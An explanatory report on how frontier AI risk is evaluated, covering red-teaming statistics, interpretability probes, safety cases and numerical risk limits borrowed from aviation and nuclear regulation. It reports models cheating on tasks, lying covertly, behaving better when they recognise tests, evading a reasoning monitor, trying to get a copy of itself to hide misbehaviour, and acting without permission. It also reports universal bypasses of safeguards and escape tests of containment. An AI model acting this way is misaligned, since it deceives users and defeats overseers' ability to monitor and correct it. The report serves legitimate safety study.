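METR does not consider any of these figures robust. The upper limit of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, is so high because excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most.

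Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring how often a model does what people asked. It is less suitable for showing that a model lacks an ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to complete the task legitimately. A regulator assessing a claim of inability should therefore not rely on the 11-hour figure alone.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but METR's own measurement did little to support it. OpenAI also had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR did not change its conclusions after OpenAI's review, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

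### Testing safeguards by trying to break them

If a model has a dangerous ability, its safety depends partly on safeguards, such as training it to refuse certain requests and filtering its answers. In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, people search for ways past these safeguards, within the limits of their time, money and skill.

Suppose a team finds ways through a safeguard at an average rate of λ per hour. If the team works for T hours without finding one, the zero-failure bound supports 95% confidence that λ is below about 3/T. After 300 such hours, the team can claim at that confidence level that people like them would find fewer than one way through per 100 hours of work. A thousand equally skilled attackers spending ten hours each might still find up to 100, and even one could be enough for others to get through if the attacker who found it shares it.

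The calculation also assumes that the rate stays constant. It may fall as testers run out of obvious ideas, or jump when someone publishes a new technique. The testers' skill matters at least as much as their hours, because a hundred hours of testing by amateurs may reveal less than one hour by an expert. But attackers might make slower progress than testers, because companies often let testers continue after behavior that would get an attacker's account banned.

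AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal bypass of GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking, according to The Decoder. A universal bypass is a single method that works for many different requests. A five-hour test would have missed it. A configuration problem then kept AISI from checking the final version of the safeguards, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The test proved that experts could defeat the version they attacked, but it didn't establish how strong the final version was.

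If testers spend many hours attacking a system without breaking its safeguards, that can support a claim about how much effort an attack takes, for example that a lone attacker of average skill would probably need more than a weekend. If the same team spends the same effort on two versions of the system, the hours can also show which is harder to break. They can't show that no attack would work. After developers change the safeguards, testers need to try new methods as well as the one that worked before, because the developers may have blocked only that method.

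An attack's reported success rate also depends on how testers measure success. If an attack works on 1% of attempts, testers who try it once per request will report a success rate of 1%, while those who try it 100 times per request and count any success will report about 63%. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite research which found that differences between published rates often come from such choices more than from the quality of the attacks.

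They also cite experiments in which models gave dishonest answers that fooled every monitor that looked only at outputs. The answers looked harmful but contained deliberate mistakes that made them useless. Testers who count such an answer as a successful attack will underestimate the model's safety. Someone with the right expertise has to check whether the answer would work.

### Models that recognise tests

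In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, published results from training models to avoid "covert actions", such as lying or secretly breaking rules. Across 26 sets of tests, the training reduced the rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 model and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and the researchers showed that this awareness itself made covert actions less common. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models getting better at recognising tests, in which case the rates in ordinary use would be higher than 0.4% and 0.3%.

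The problem persisted in 2026. Vishwarupe and colleagues quote the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that models distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the test environment. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues describe behaviour that undermines human control as a major practical challenge for safety testing. They call for tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested and may hide what it can do (sandbagging).

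A simple calculation shows how much this weakens a clean result. Suppose a model recognises a fraction r of its tests and always behaves well in those. If it misbehaves with probability p in real use, its rate of misbehaviour in testing is (1 − r)p. After n clean tests, the 95% upper confidence limit on p is then about 3/[n(1 − r)] instead of 3/n. If the model recognises 90% of the tests, testers need ten times as many to reach the same limit, and no number is enough if it recognises all of them. Testers rarely know r, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

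This affects every test that uses a model's behaviour under observation to predict how it will behave elsewhere. Tests of what a model *can* do are less vulnerable than tests of what it *will* do, because a success still proves an ability even if the model detected the test. In tests of what a model will do, even a finding of bad behaviour can mislead, since a model might break a rule in an obvious simulation because nothing real is at stake.

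METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's visible faults somewhat reassuring, because they suggest that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. If future models show far fewer faults, METR might become more worried, since the models may have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had told METR that GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Fewer recorded faults could mean either that a model is safer or that it hides its faults better, and evaluators can't tell which from test scores alone.

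### Evidence from inside the model

Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a model, which might reveal things that tests of its behaviour miss. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic reported that they had trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could inspect the model's parameters and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. This is good evidence that deeper access helps, but it doesn't show how much interpretability contributed, because searching the training data also helped, and the teams knew that there was something to find.

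Researchers at Anthropic later used interpretability methods to find patterns of activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent being in a test. When they suppressed these patterns and reran some tests, some kinds of bad behaviour became more common, which suggests that the ordinary results had made the model look better than it was. But the researchers couldn't be sure that they had suppressed every form of test recognition, or that they hadn't changed something else in the model.

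A method that needs less computation is a "probe", a simple formula that detects a particular pattern in a model's internal activity. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained probes to detect deception. When they allowed false alarms on 1% of ordinary responses, a probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses in their tests. The researchers still considered the probes too unreliable to be a robust defence.

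Those figures are less impressive if deception is rare. If one response in 10,000 is deceptive, a million responses contain 100 deceptive ones. The probe would catch at least 95 of them but would also flag about 10,000 honest responses, so fewer than 1% of the flagged responses would be deceptive. Measuring the probe's accuracy also required knowing which responses were deceptive. Nobody has that information for a new frontier model, and a probe trained on simple lies may miss other kinds of deception.

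For now, interpretability is better at finding problems than at ruling them out. A suspicious pattern gives investigators a reason to look further, but finding none may only mean they don't know what to look for. Outside testers also need access to do this work. METR says the usual pre-release tests can't establish whether a model has merely learned to evade monitoring, because that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems. A regulator who wants this evidence would first have to secure that access.

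## Structured safety arguments

A safety case combines the evidence about one system in one setting into a written argument about its safety. A developer may have a proof about a network filter, clean results from three million ordinary requests and two weeks of failed attacks on its safeguards, and still not know whether to release its model, because each piece of evidence answers only part of that question. Britain formally introduced safety cases for nuclear power in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and companies now also use them for cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

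### How a safety case is built

A safety case begins with a top claim, such as "this model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks if we sell access to it online". The context is part of the claim. A developer that sells access online can withdraw the model later, but nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded, so a claim about a downloadable model has to cover risks further into the future.

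No single test could settle such a broad claim, so a safety case breaks it into sub-claims until each is narrow enough for evidence to support directly. Each step has an inference rule that explains why the sub-claims are enough. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) mostly uses two rules. Decomposition splits a claim into parts. For example, a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk if none of the ways to misuse it does. Substitution replaces a claim with one about something similar that is easier to test. For example, a model can't find weaknesses in a power company's software if it can't find them in a set of practice programs.

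Each rule depends on a side-claim. The decomposition works only if the list of misuses is complete and risks that are acceptable individually are also acceptable together. The substitution works only if the practice programs are similar enough to the real software. Writers easily leave side-claims out because they sound like common sense, and a reviewer may not notice an unstated assumption.

The lowest claims rest directly on evidence. A careful safety case also lists and answers each defeater, which is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference.

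### A template for cyber risk

Goemans and colleagues, from the Centre for the Governance of AI and AISI, wrote their template for a developer who wants to argue that a model isn't capable enough to add much to the risk of cyberattacks. The one branch they worked out in detail concerns a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst, with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend on attacking critical infrastructure such as the water supply. The model gives this person "uplift" if it raises them at least to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, who has one to three years of professional experience.

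| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The system poses no unacceptable cyber risk if the developer releases it | Separate claims about known and new kinds of attack, which together cover every attack |
| New kinds of attack pose no unacceptable risk | Monitoring of the system and of attacks elsewhere; a procedure for revising the safety case; an emergency plan for taking the system offline |
| Known kinds of attack pose no unacceptable risk | A separate claim for each "risk model", a combination of attacker, method and target |
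| The list of risk models is good enough | Risk studies by recognised outside bodies, or an outside check of the developer's own study |
| The system can't give a technical non-expert uplift in finding or exploiting weaknesses in critical infrastructure | Low scores on two sets of practice tasks, one for finding weaknesses and one for exploiting them |
| The tasks predict real ability, and the score limits match real attackers' skills | Experiments in which people of different skill levels try the tasks; experts' estimates |
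| The way of running the tests suits the risk | Expert opinion on whether to test the model alone, with a person guiding it, or as a helper to people |
| The scores are correct | The results, plus independent reviews or second analyses |
| The testers got the best out of the system | Reports and transcripts for outside review; published guidelines; audits of the developer; fine-tuning on good examples; a watch on the techniques that others use |
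| The system did not underperform on purpose | Fine-tuning on good examples, which should reveal hidden abilities |

Some side-claims have no evidence. For example, Goemans and colleagues assume that poor testing and deliberate underperformance are the only important reasons testers might underestimate an ability.

Suppose, for example, that data analysts using only internet search solve 20% of the tasks for finding weaknesses, and apprentices solve 45%. A developer could leave a margin by setting the limit for the model's score at 35%. If the model's best score is 28% and the side-claims hold, the model can't raise a data analyst to apprentice level in this part of an attack.

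Extending the argument from this one attacker to all others requires a further assumption. Goemans and colleagues want developers to test at least the "easiest" risk models, those that require the least skill, because a system that can't help with these is unlikely to help with harder ones. This is usually true of people, but developers can't assume it of AI systems, because GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones in Irregular's tests.

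Uplift also measures only skill. A model could leave every attacker's skill unchanged while letting each one attack a hundred times as many targets, and the claim about uplift would still be true. Goemans and colleagues list this problem as a subject for further research.

The claim about new kinds of attack is the weakest. Its evidence is mostly plans to detect and respond to an attack, but the harm might come before anyone notices, and a developer would lose a lot of money by taking a popular model offline. Goemans and colleagues record both points as defeaters and leave them for a full safety case to answer.

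They suggest answers to two others:

- A developer under commercial pressure may choose tasks that its system does badly on. Outside experts can check the choice, or the developer can follow a published standard for tasks. It would also help if the developer fixed the tasks and limits before anyone ran the tests, and disclosed every set of tasks it had tried.
- An attacker may be able to fine-tune the model on better data than the testers have, such as a private database of software weaknesses. A lower score limit would leave room for the improvement. To show how much room is enough, the developer could fine-tune the model on more and more data and see whether its scores level off. This defeater matters little for a data analyst with $1,000, but it could be fatal to the same claim about a hostile government.

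### Four types of argument

In *Safety Cases*, a paper from March 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues distinguish four ways of arguing that an AI system won't cause a catastrophe:

- Inability: the system couldn't do it, even without safeguards.
- Control: the safeguards around the system would prevent it.
- Trustworthiness: the system could do it, but behaves well reliably enough that it won't.
- Deference: a credible AI adviser judges that the system is safe.

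Developers relied mostly on inability arguments in 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches such an argument, broken down into red lines like those of IDAIS, and warns that it might not be sufficient even for near-term systems. Developers can no longer make this argument about cyberattacks for the strongest models. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that both models meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity and its High threshold for biological and chemical capabilities. A developer can still argue inability for a much weaker model, or for a harm far beyond what a strong model can do.

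In 2024, Anthropic sketched parts of safety cases for a harder situation, in which developers can't rule out that a model could cause a catastrophe or might hide its abilities and undermine monitoring. Control is the most usable argument there, because a developer can test safeguards by attacking them. But the tests can go out of date with each new model. In some of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. A control argument that depended on this monitor would have been weaker for the new version, even with the same safeguards.

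Trustworthiness is much harder to establish, because models recognise when they are being tested, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. Although tests of behaviour can't do much at present to prove a claim of trustworthiness, they can refute one. For example, Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after finding that it deceived users more than its predecessor and acted without permission. Deference to an AI adviser is not yet usable, because someone would first have to show that the adviser is trustworthy.

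### How doubts add up

Suppose that an argument has four premises, that the conclusion follows only if all of them are true, and that reviewers have 95% confidence in each. The chance that at least one premise is false can't be more than the four doubts added together, so

P(all four true) ≥ 1 − (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.80

If four premises are independent and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all four are true is 0.95^4, or about 81%. It could be as high as 95% if the four doubts share one source, such as doubt about whether the developer's records are accurate. The conclusion might also be true even if a premise is false, since a model can be harmless even if its testers did a poor job. But if we don't know how the premises are related, the argument guarantees only that the conclusion is at least 80% likely.

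The cyber template has about a dozen claims that could be false, even with only one risk model. If reviewers are 95% confident in each of twelve claims, their confidence in the conclusion is only guaranteed to be at least 40%, or 54% if the claims are independent. To guarantee 95% confidence in the conclusion, they would need about 99.6% confidence in every claim.

A second, separate argument for the same conclusion can reduce doubt. If two arguments each leave a doubt of 20% and fail independently, the combined doubt is 4%, but independence is unlikely when the same company wrote both. Bev Littlewood and David Wright (2007) studied this in *The Use of Multilegged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims for Software-Based Systems*. In a fairly plausible example, a second argument cut the doubt by two-thirds. They also found cases in which entirely favourable extra evidence lowered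 overall confidence, as can happen when surprisingly clean test results suggest that the test is broken.

Safety engineers disagree about whether such numbers mean anything. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017), the NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway reviewed methods for calculating confidence. Their proposers had rarely tested these methods in experiments or on past cases. They usually gave one example in which the answer looked plausible, and Graydon and Holloway constructed others in which it didn't.

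In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby defend a limited use of numbers. They want reviewers to check first that the argument is logically sound. Reviewers can then combine probabilities through its steps, but they should also look at the recorded doubts and should not reduce their confidence to a single figure. Goemans and colleagues treat every claim in their template as either true or false, though they think adding probabilities might improve it. They are much more sceptical about numerical limits on risk, which they say would suggest a precision nobody can yet achieve.

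The arithmetic is sound, but the 95% is only a judgment, because nobody has measured how often a claim like "the list of risk models is good enough" turns out to be true. The calculation is useful for showing that combining a dozen fairly confident judgments doesn't produce a confident conclusion. It would make a poor pass mark, because a developer that needed 95% overall could raise its estimates until it got there.

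### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, which BAE Systems had prepared for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005 to show that the aircraft was acceptably safe to operate.

The government asked the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he concluded that fuel had probably leaked or overflowed into a bay where the wing joins the fuselage and caught fire on a pipe carrying very hot air. The design had contained this danger for many years, and the safety case was meant to find such dangers. Haddon-Cave considered the safety case the best opportunity to prevent the accident.

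The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", and did not tell the ministry how many hazards it had left that way. QinetiQ, the ministry's independent adviser, supported the sign-off without having read BAE's reports.

Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and having people who know the aircraft write them instead of outside contractors. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", to focus attention on what could go wrong.

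### Whether safety cases work

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that people who have to show that a system is safe will fall into confirmation bias, looking for evidence that it is safe and explaining away the rest. She wanted engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe instead. She also objected that the support for safety cases came mostly from opinion, with little data on whether they prevented accidents.

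Research since then hasn't closed that gap. In *Should Healthcare Providers Do Safety Cases?* (2016), Mark Sujan and colleagues reviewed practice in six British industries. They thought hospitals could use safety cases to set out their risks, but did not recommend them as a way for regulators to establish that care is acceptably safe. They also noted complaints that safety cases encourage box-ticking. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), William Greenwell and colleagues found errors of reasoning in the three real safety arguments they examined.

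Such studies describe the quality of safety cases, not their effect on accidents. That effect is hard to measure because industries tend to adopt safety cases along with other reforms. For example, Britain required them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988, but it also set up a new regulator and changed many other rules.

Defenders of safety cases accept that confirmation bias is a danger. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend searching hard for defeaters while writing the safety case, and recording each one and how the writers resolved it. A reviewer can then see which doubts the writers considered and which they chose to tolerate. Clymer and colleagues suggest that regulators should also read a "risk case", an argument by someone else that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk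 cases, and that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases. Having someone argue the opposite side would directly address Leveson's criticism, and this history is a weak reason against it.

Adversarial review requires a reviewer who reads the evidence. The Nimrod's independent adviser didn't, so formal independence is not enough. A regulator would need to ask how long the reviewers had, what they could see, and whether they would lose business by objecting. The Nimrod safety case did leave a written record, without which Haddon-Cave would have found it much harder to establish how many hazards BAE had left open and who had failed to ask about them.

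### Criticism of safety cases for frontier AI

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, of the University of York, agree that safety cases are useful, but they think AI researchers use the term without enough of the method. Papers on AI safety cases usually justify them by citing their use in nuclear power and aviation. That record supports AI safety cases only if the methods carry over to AI.

Feakins and colleagues mainly object to the timing of most published AI safety cases, which argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong with it. In aviation, they write, an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests such as firing birds into an engine are only one step. For an AI model, the equivalent decisions might include changing the training to limit its knowledge of weapons, or considering in advance whether a new design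 would make its reasoning harder to read.

Feakins and colleagues also find fault with individual arguments. In the cyber template, the claim about new kinds of attack is followed directly by evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. The criticism is fair, because having a monitoring plan doesn't show that the monitors would catch a new kind of attack. Feakins and colleagues also object to the suggestion that an organisation's safety culture matters only for systems with low capabilities. They think it may matter more as systems become more capable and harder to understand.

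A safety case that only confirms a decision the developer has already made has been called "paper safety". According to Feakins and colleagues, Ryan Greenblatt has a related worry that writing safety cases harms people's reasoning, and he thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development.

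The proposed remedy is to start from a risk assessment. The developer identifies the hazards, assesses and controls each risk, decides what level of risk is acceptable, and keeps monitoring. The safety case records this work from the start of development until the system is retired. Two example hazards are a model that helps people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a model that only pretends to share its developer's aims.

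The criticism of timing is convincing, because the OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in an internal evaluation, and a safety case about release would not have covered them. However, Goemans and colleagues deliberately limited their template to release decisions, and said that a comprehensive safety case for a frontier model did not seem feasible yet.

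*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that traditional safety cases assume a fixed specification and known ways of failing. AI developers, by contrast, discover what a model can do after they have trained it, and its behaviour can change with a new prompt or tool. A company that builds on another developer's model may not know when that model changes. Records of careful training are therefore weaker evidence about the finished model than design records are about an aircraft, so developers still need to test the model itself.

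### OpenAI's safety cases

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and gets rewards for success. The company called safety cases "an aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. It acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because new behaviour can emerge at each level of capability. The guidelines did not cover the use of finished models, inside or outside the company.

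OpenAI organised its safeguards into alignment training, containment and monitoring, and several would produce evidence that a reviewer could use. Its guidelines call for developers to track whether models recognise tests, set levels at which training must stop, and store agents' transcripts in a form that nobody can edit later, so that investigators can rely on them. According to Mowshowitz, the guidelines also call for written dissents, an account of the remaining risks, and approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. He thought they would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully implemented them, but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

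By November, OpenAI had listed safety cases among its new processes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). According to the document, a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before public release. OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access. It keeps testing this containment by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape, or contact agents they should not be able to reach.

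OpenAI's argument for the research stage is a control argument. OpenAI says it can't yet rely fully on alignment to prevent harm, so it depends on containment and monitoring. The central claim is that several layers of protection are together sufficient, given the model's capabilities and access. As with combined filters, a reviewer would need to know how often the layers fail together. The models used to test the containment by attacking it should be at least as capable as the model inside it.

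Outsiders can't check any of this from a public description, but some will soon see more. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose assessments it says will complement its safety cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, with access to training data, monitoring systems and unreleased models. They will assess four claims about subversion, meaning covert action against the developer's intentions:

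1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
2. Strong tests and attacks do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

These four claims are close to the middle of a safety case. The last one matters most because, if models can hide their reasoning, finding no subversion in tests or internal use is weak evidence that there was none. GPT-6.2 Astra's improvement at evading monitoring is a defeater for the last claim, and so weakens the two before it.

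Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. These terms are better than METR's for GPT-5.6 Sol, which let OpenAI block some conclusions entirely. Apollo can still publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but says it falls short of Sam Altman's pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

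### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's equivalent is a series of risk reports, which it plans to publish every three to six months under version 3 of its safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the reports should describe the company's models, how they could cause harm and the safeguards, analyse the risk, and review past decisions. Anthropic also intends to say when a model is dangerous in absolute terms, even if it adds little risk because competitors have similar models. A regulator needs that distinction because a model can be no worse than its competitors and still not be acceptably safe. Lee and colleagues make a similar point about comparing an AI system with an older one that nobody ever certified.

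In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its models, mainly Claude Opus 4, would sabotage people's work in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic put the risk at "very low, but not completely negligible". It was moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals (a trustworthiness argument) and that it couldn't carry out complicated sabotage without being caught (an inability argument). Because neither claim was certain, Anthropic also analysed the most important routes to harm one by one.

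METR, an outside organization, and a separate team at Anthropic each reviewed the report. Both agreed with its overall assessment of the risk but had doubts about some of its arguments and evidence. Under the newer policy, Anthropic says only that it will "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public reviews from outsiders, and it can change the policy at any time. Readers can compare successive reports and check whether earlier judgments held up, but they have to rely on reviewers with inside access for most of the evidence about how the models behave within the company.

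## Numerical risk estimates and limits

Anthropic's phrase "very low, but not completely negligible" could mean one in a thousand or one in a million. Engineers in older industries put numbers on such judgments with probabilistic risk assessment, in which they trace the ways an accident could happen and estimate how likely each one is. Regulators can then compare the result with a numerical limit.

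### How an event tree works

An event tree starts from one initiating event and traces what happens next, depending on whether each safeguard works or fails. A fault tree starts from an accident and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it, as Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*.

A hypothetical nuclear reactor needs electricity to cool its core after it shuts down. It loses outside power once in ten years. It has two diesel generators, and each fails to start one time in a hundred. If both fail, engineers have a few hours to restore power, and they fail to do so one time in ten.

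| What happens | Calculation | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| The first generator starts | 0.1 × 0.99 | 0.099 |
| The first fails, the second starts | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.99 | 0.00099 |
| Both fail, but engineers restore power in time | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.9 | 0.000009 |
| Both fail, power stays off and the core overheats | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 0.000001 |

On these figures, the core would overheat once in a million years. A full assessment has many such trees, one for each initiating event, and multiplies the frequency of each outcome by the harm it would do.

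The second 0.01 in the last row is correct only if the generators fail independently. What the calculation needs is the probability that the second generator fails when the first has already failed. Suppose that one failure in ten has a cause that stops both, such as contaminated fuel or a mistake that a mechanic made on each. Then

P(both fail) ≈ 0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0011

This is about 11 times the figure in the table, so the core would overheat about once in 90,000 years. Multiplying the failure probabilities gives a triple failure, with a third generator added, that is a hundred times rarer than a double one. But if the shared cause stops the third generator too, adding it reduces the risk by less than 10%.

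Sometimes the initiating event itself disables the safeguards. Suppose that once in a thousand years a flood cuts the outside power and drowns both generators, and that engineers then fail to restore power half the time. This path alone adds 0.0005 a year, 500 times the original estimate. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the outside power, the tsunami that followed flooded most of the emergency generators, and three reactors melted down. The same kind of failure can happen at an AI developer. One stolen password might let an intruder both copy a model and switch off the monitor that should have raised the alarm.

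### A billion flight hours

In the United States, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing its flight and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*).

The number comes from a rough calculation. When aviation authorities chose it, serious accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. The authorities wanted new designs to do no worse, which meant at most one such accident in ten million hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred kinds of potentially catastrophic failure and divided this allowance equally among them, giving each a limit of one in a billion hours. Because the limit applies to each kind of failure separately, an aircraft that only just met it for all hundred would still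 have a catastrophic failure every ten million hours on average.

For physical parts, manufacturers can support the number with tests, service records and fault trees. They don't try to measure a failure rate for software, because nobody could run the tests for long enough. Instead, as Levy and Perl describe, engineers first work out how critical each function of the aircraft is. The standard for airborne software, DO-178, then sets how strictly the software's developers must work, though meeting it does not produce a failure rate. For the most critical software, developers must trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and independent people must repeat many of the checks.

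Levy and Perl report that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under DO-178, but this depends on what counts as a failure. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to false readings from a single sensor. The software did what its specification required. Rigorous development is good evidence that software meets its specification, but weaker evidence that the specification is right. DO-178 would also be hard to apply to a frontier model, because no engineer wrote the model's parameters and nobody can trace a requirement to the parameters that implement it.

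### What American reactors have to achieve

The first American nuclear power station opened in 1957, but nobody had a method for estimating a reactor's risk numerically until 1975. Regulators instead worked from pessimistic assumptions about hypothetical accidents and required several layers of protection, according to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025) by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors. The NRC's advisory committee called for numerical goals in 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island.

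The committee's 1980 trial proposal shows how political such a number is. The committee estimated that pollution from coal kills between 10 and 200 people for every ten billion kilowatt hours of electricity. For the same amount of nuclear power, it proposed an upper limit of ten delayed cancer deaths and a goal of fewer than two. Even below the limit, operators would have to keep making improvements that cost up to $1 million per cancer death avoided, or $5 million per early death avoided.

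In 1986 the NRC adopted safety goals under which a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' risk of dying in an accident or from cancer. The NRC also proposed a guideline that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation. In 1990 it called a core damage frequency below one in 10,000 a year a "very useful subsidiary benchmark". The United States has more than 90 reactors, so if each one just met the benchmark, the country could expect core damage about once a century.

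A number can look precise even when the event it refers to is undefined. Nobody had defined "large" for the guideline on large releases, which made the guideline difficult to develop. After years of study, the NRC's staff concluded that they could not develop it in the form proposed (NRC, 1998).

The NRC also decided in 1990 that its numerical goals should not be licensing requirements. The plants it had sampled did better than the health goals required, but the risk estimates were too uncertain to be the basis for deciding whether a plant could run. The NRC recognised that safety depends heavily on how well people run a plant, which it could not quantify in the same way. It presumes that a plant is safe enough if it complies with the regulations, which demand conservative design and several layers of protection. The goals help the NRC judge whether those regulations are strict enough for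 reactors in general.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law combines numerical risk thresholds with a duty to keep reducing risk. In the nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 a year for each plant and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million, according to Koessler and colleagues. Between these levels, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means reducing it until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

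Suppose a thousand people near a plant each face a one-in-20,000 risk of death every year, and a new safety system would cut this to one in 100,000. Over 25 years, the system would save one life on average. If the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million, the operator would probably have to install the system at a cost of £3 million, because that exceeds the benefit but is not grossly disproportionate to it. The operator could refuse if the system cost £200 million. Drawing the line between those figures is a matter of judgment, and critics call ALARP vague and say it encourages excessive caution.

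The duty also puts the burden of proof on the operator. In a prosecution under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, the accused must show that it was not reasonably practicable to do more.

| Limit or goal | Evidence that regulators accept |
|---|---|
| US aircraft: each kind of catastrophic failure less than once in a billion flight hours | Tests, service records and fault trees for physical parts; records of rigorous development for software |
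| US reactors: core damage less than once in 10,000 reactor-years | Compliance with design and operating rules; risk assessment as one factor |
| US reactors: a large release less than once in a million reactor-years | The same, though the guideline never got a workable definition |
| UK nuclear plants: risk of death to a member of the public below one in 10,000 a year, and ALARP | A safety case, and reasons why further improvements would cost grossly more than they are worth |

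None of these limits is zero. A limit of zero would ban flying and nuclear power, and people would then travel and get their electricity in other ways that carry their own risks.

### When the risk assessment is wrong

As an earlier example showed, the chance that a safety argument is wrong can matter more than the low risk it calculates. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give the general formula. Harm can happen either when the argument is sound or when it is flawed, so the total probability is the sum of the two:

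P(harm) = P(harm and sound) + P(harm and flawed)

Each term is the probability of that state of the argument, multiplied by the probability of harm in that state:

P(harm) = P(harm | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose the calculated risk is one in a billion, the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of harm if it is flawed is one in a hundred:

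P(harm) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001

The risk is about one in a hundred thousand. It would be about the same if the assessed probability of harm were zero, so the formula also applies to mathematical proofs.

A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model's estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in the top journals get. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding and copying. Few of those errors would overturn a paper, but they show that careful people often make mistakes.

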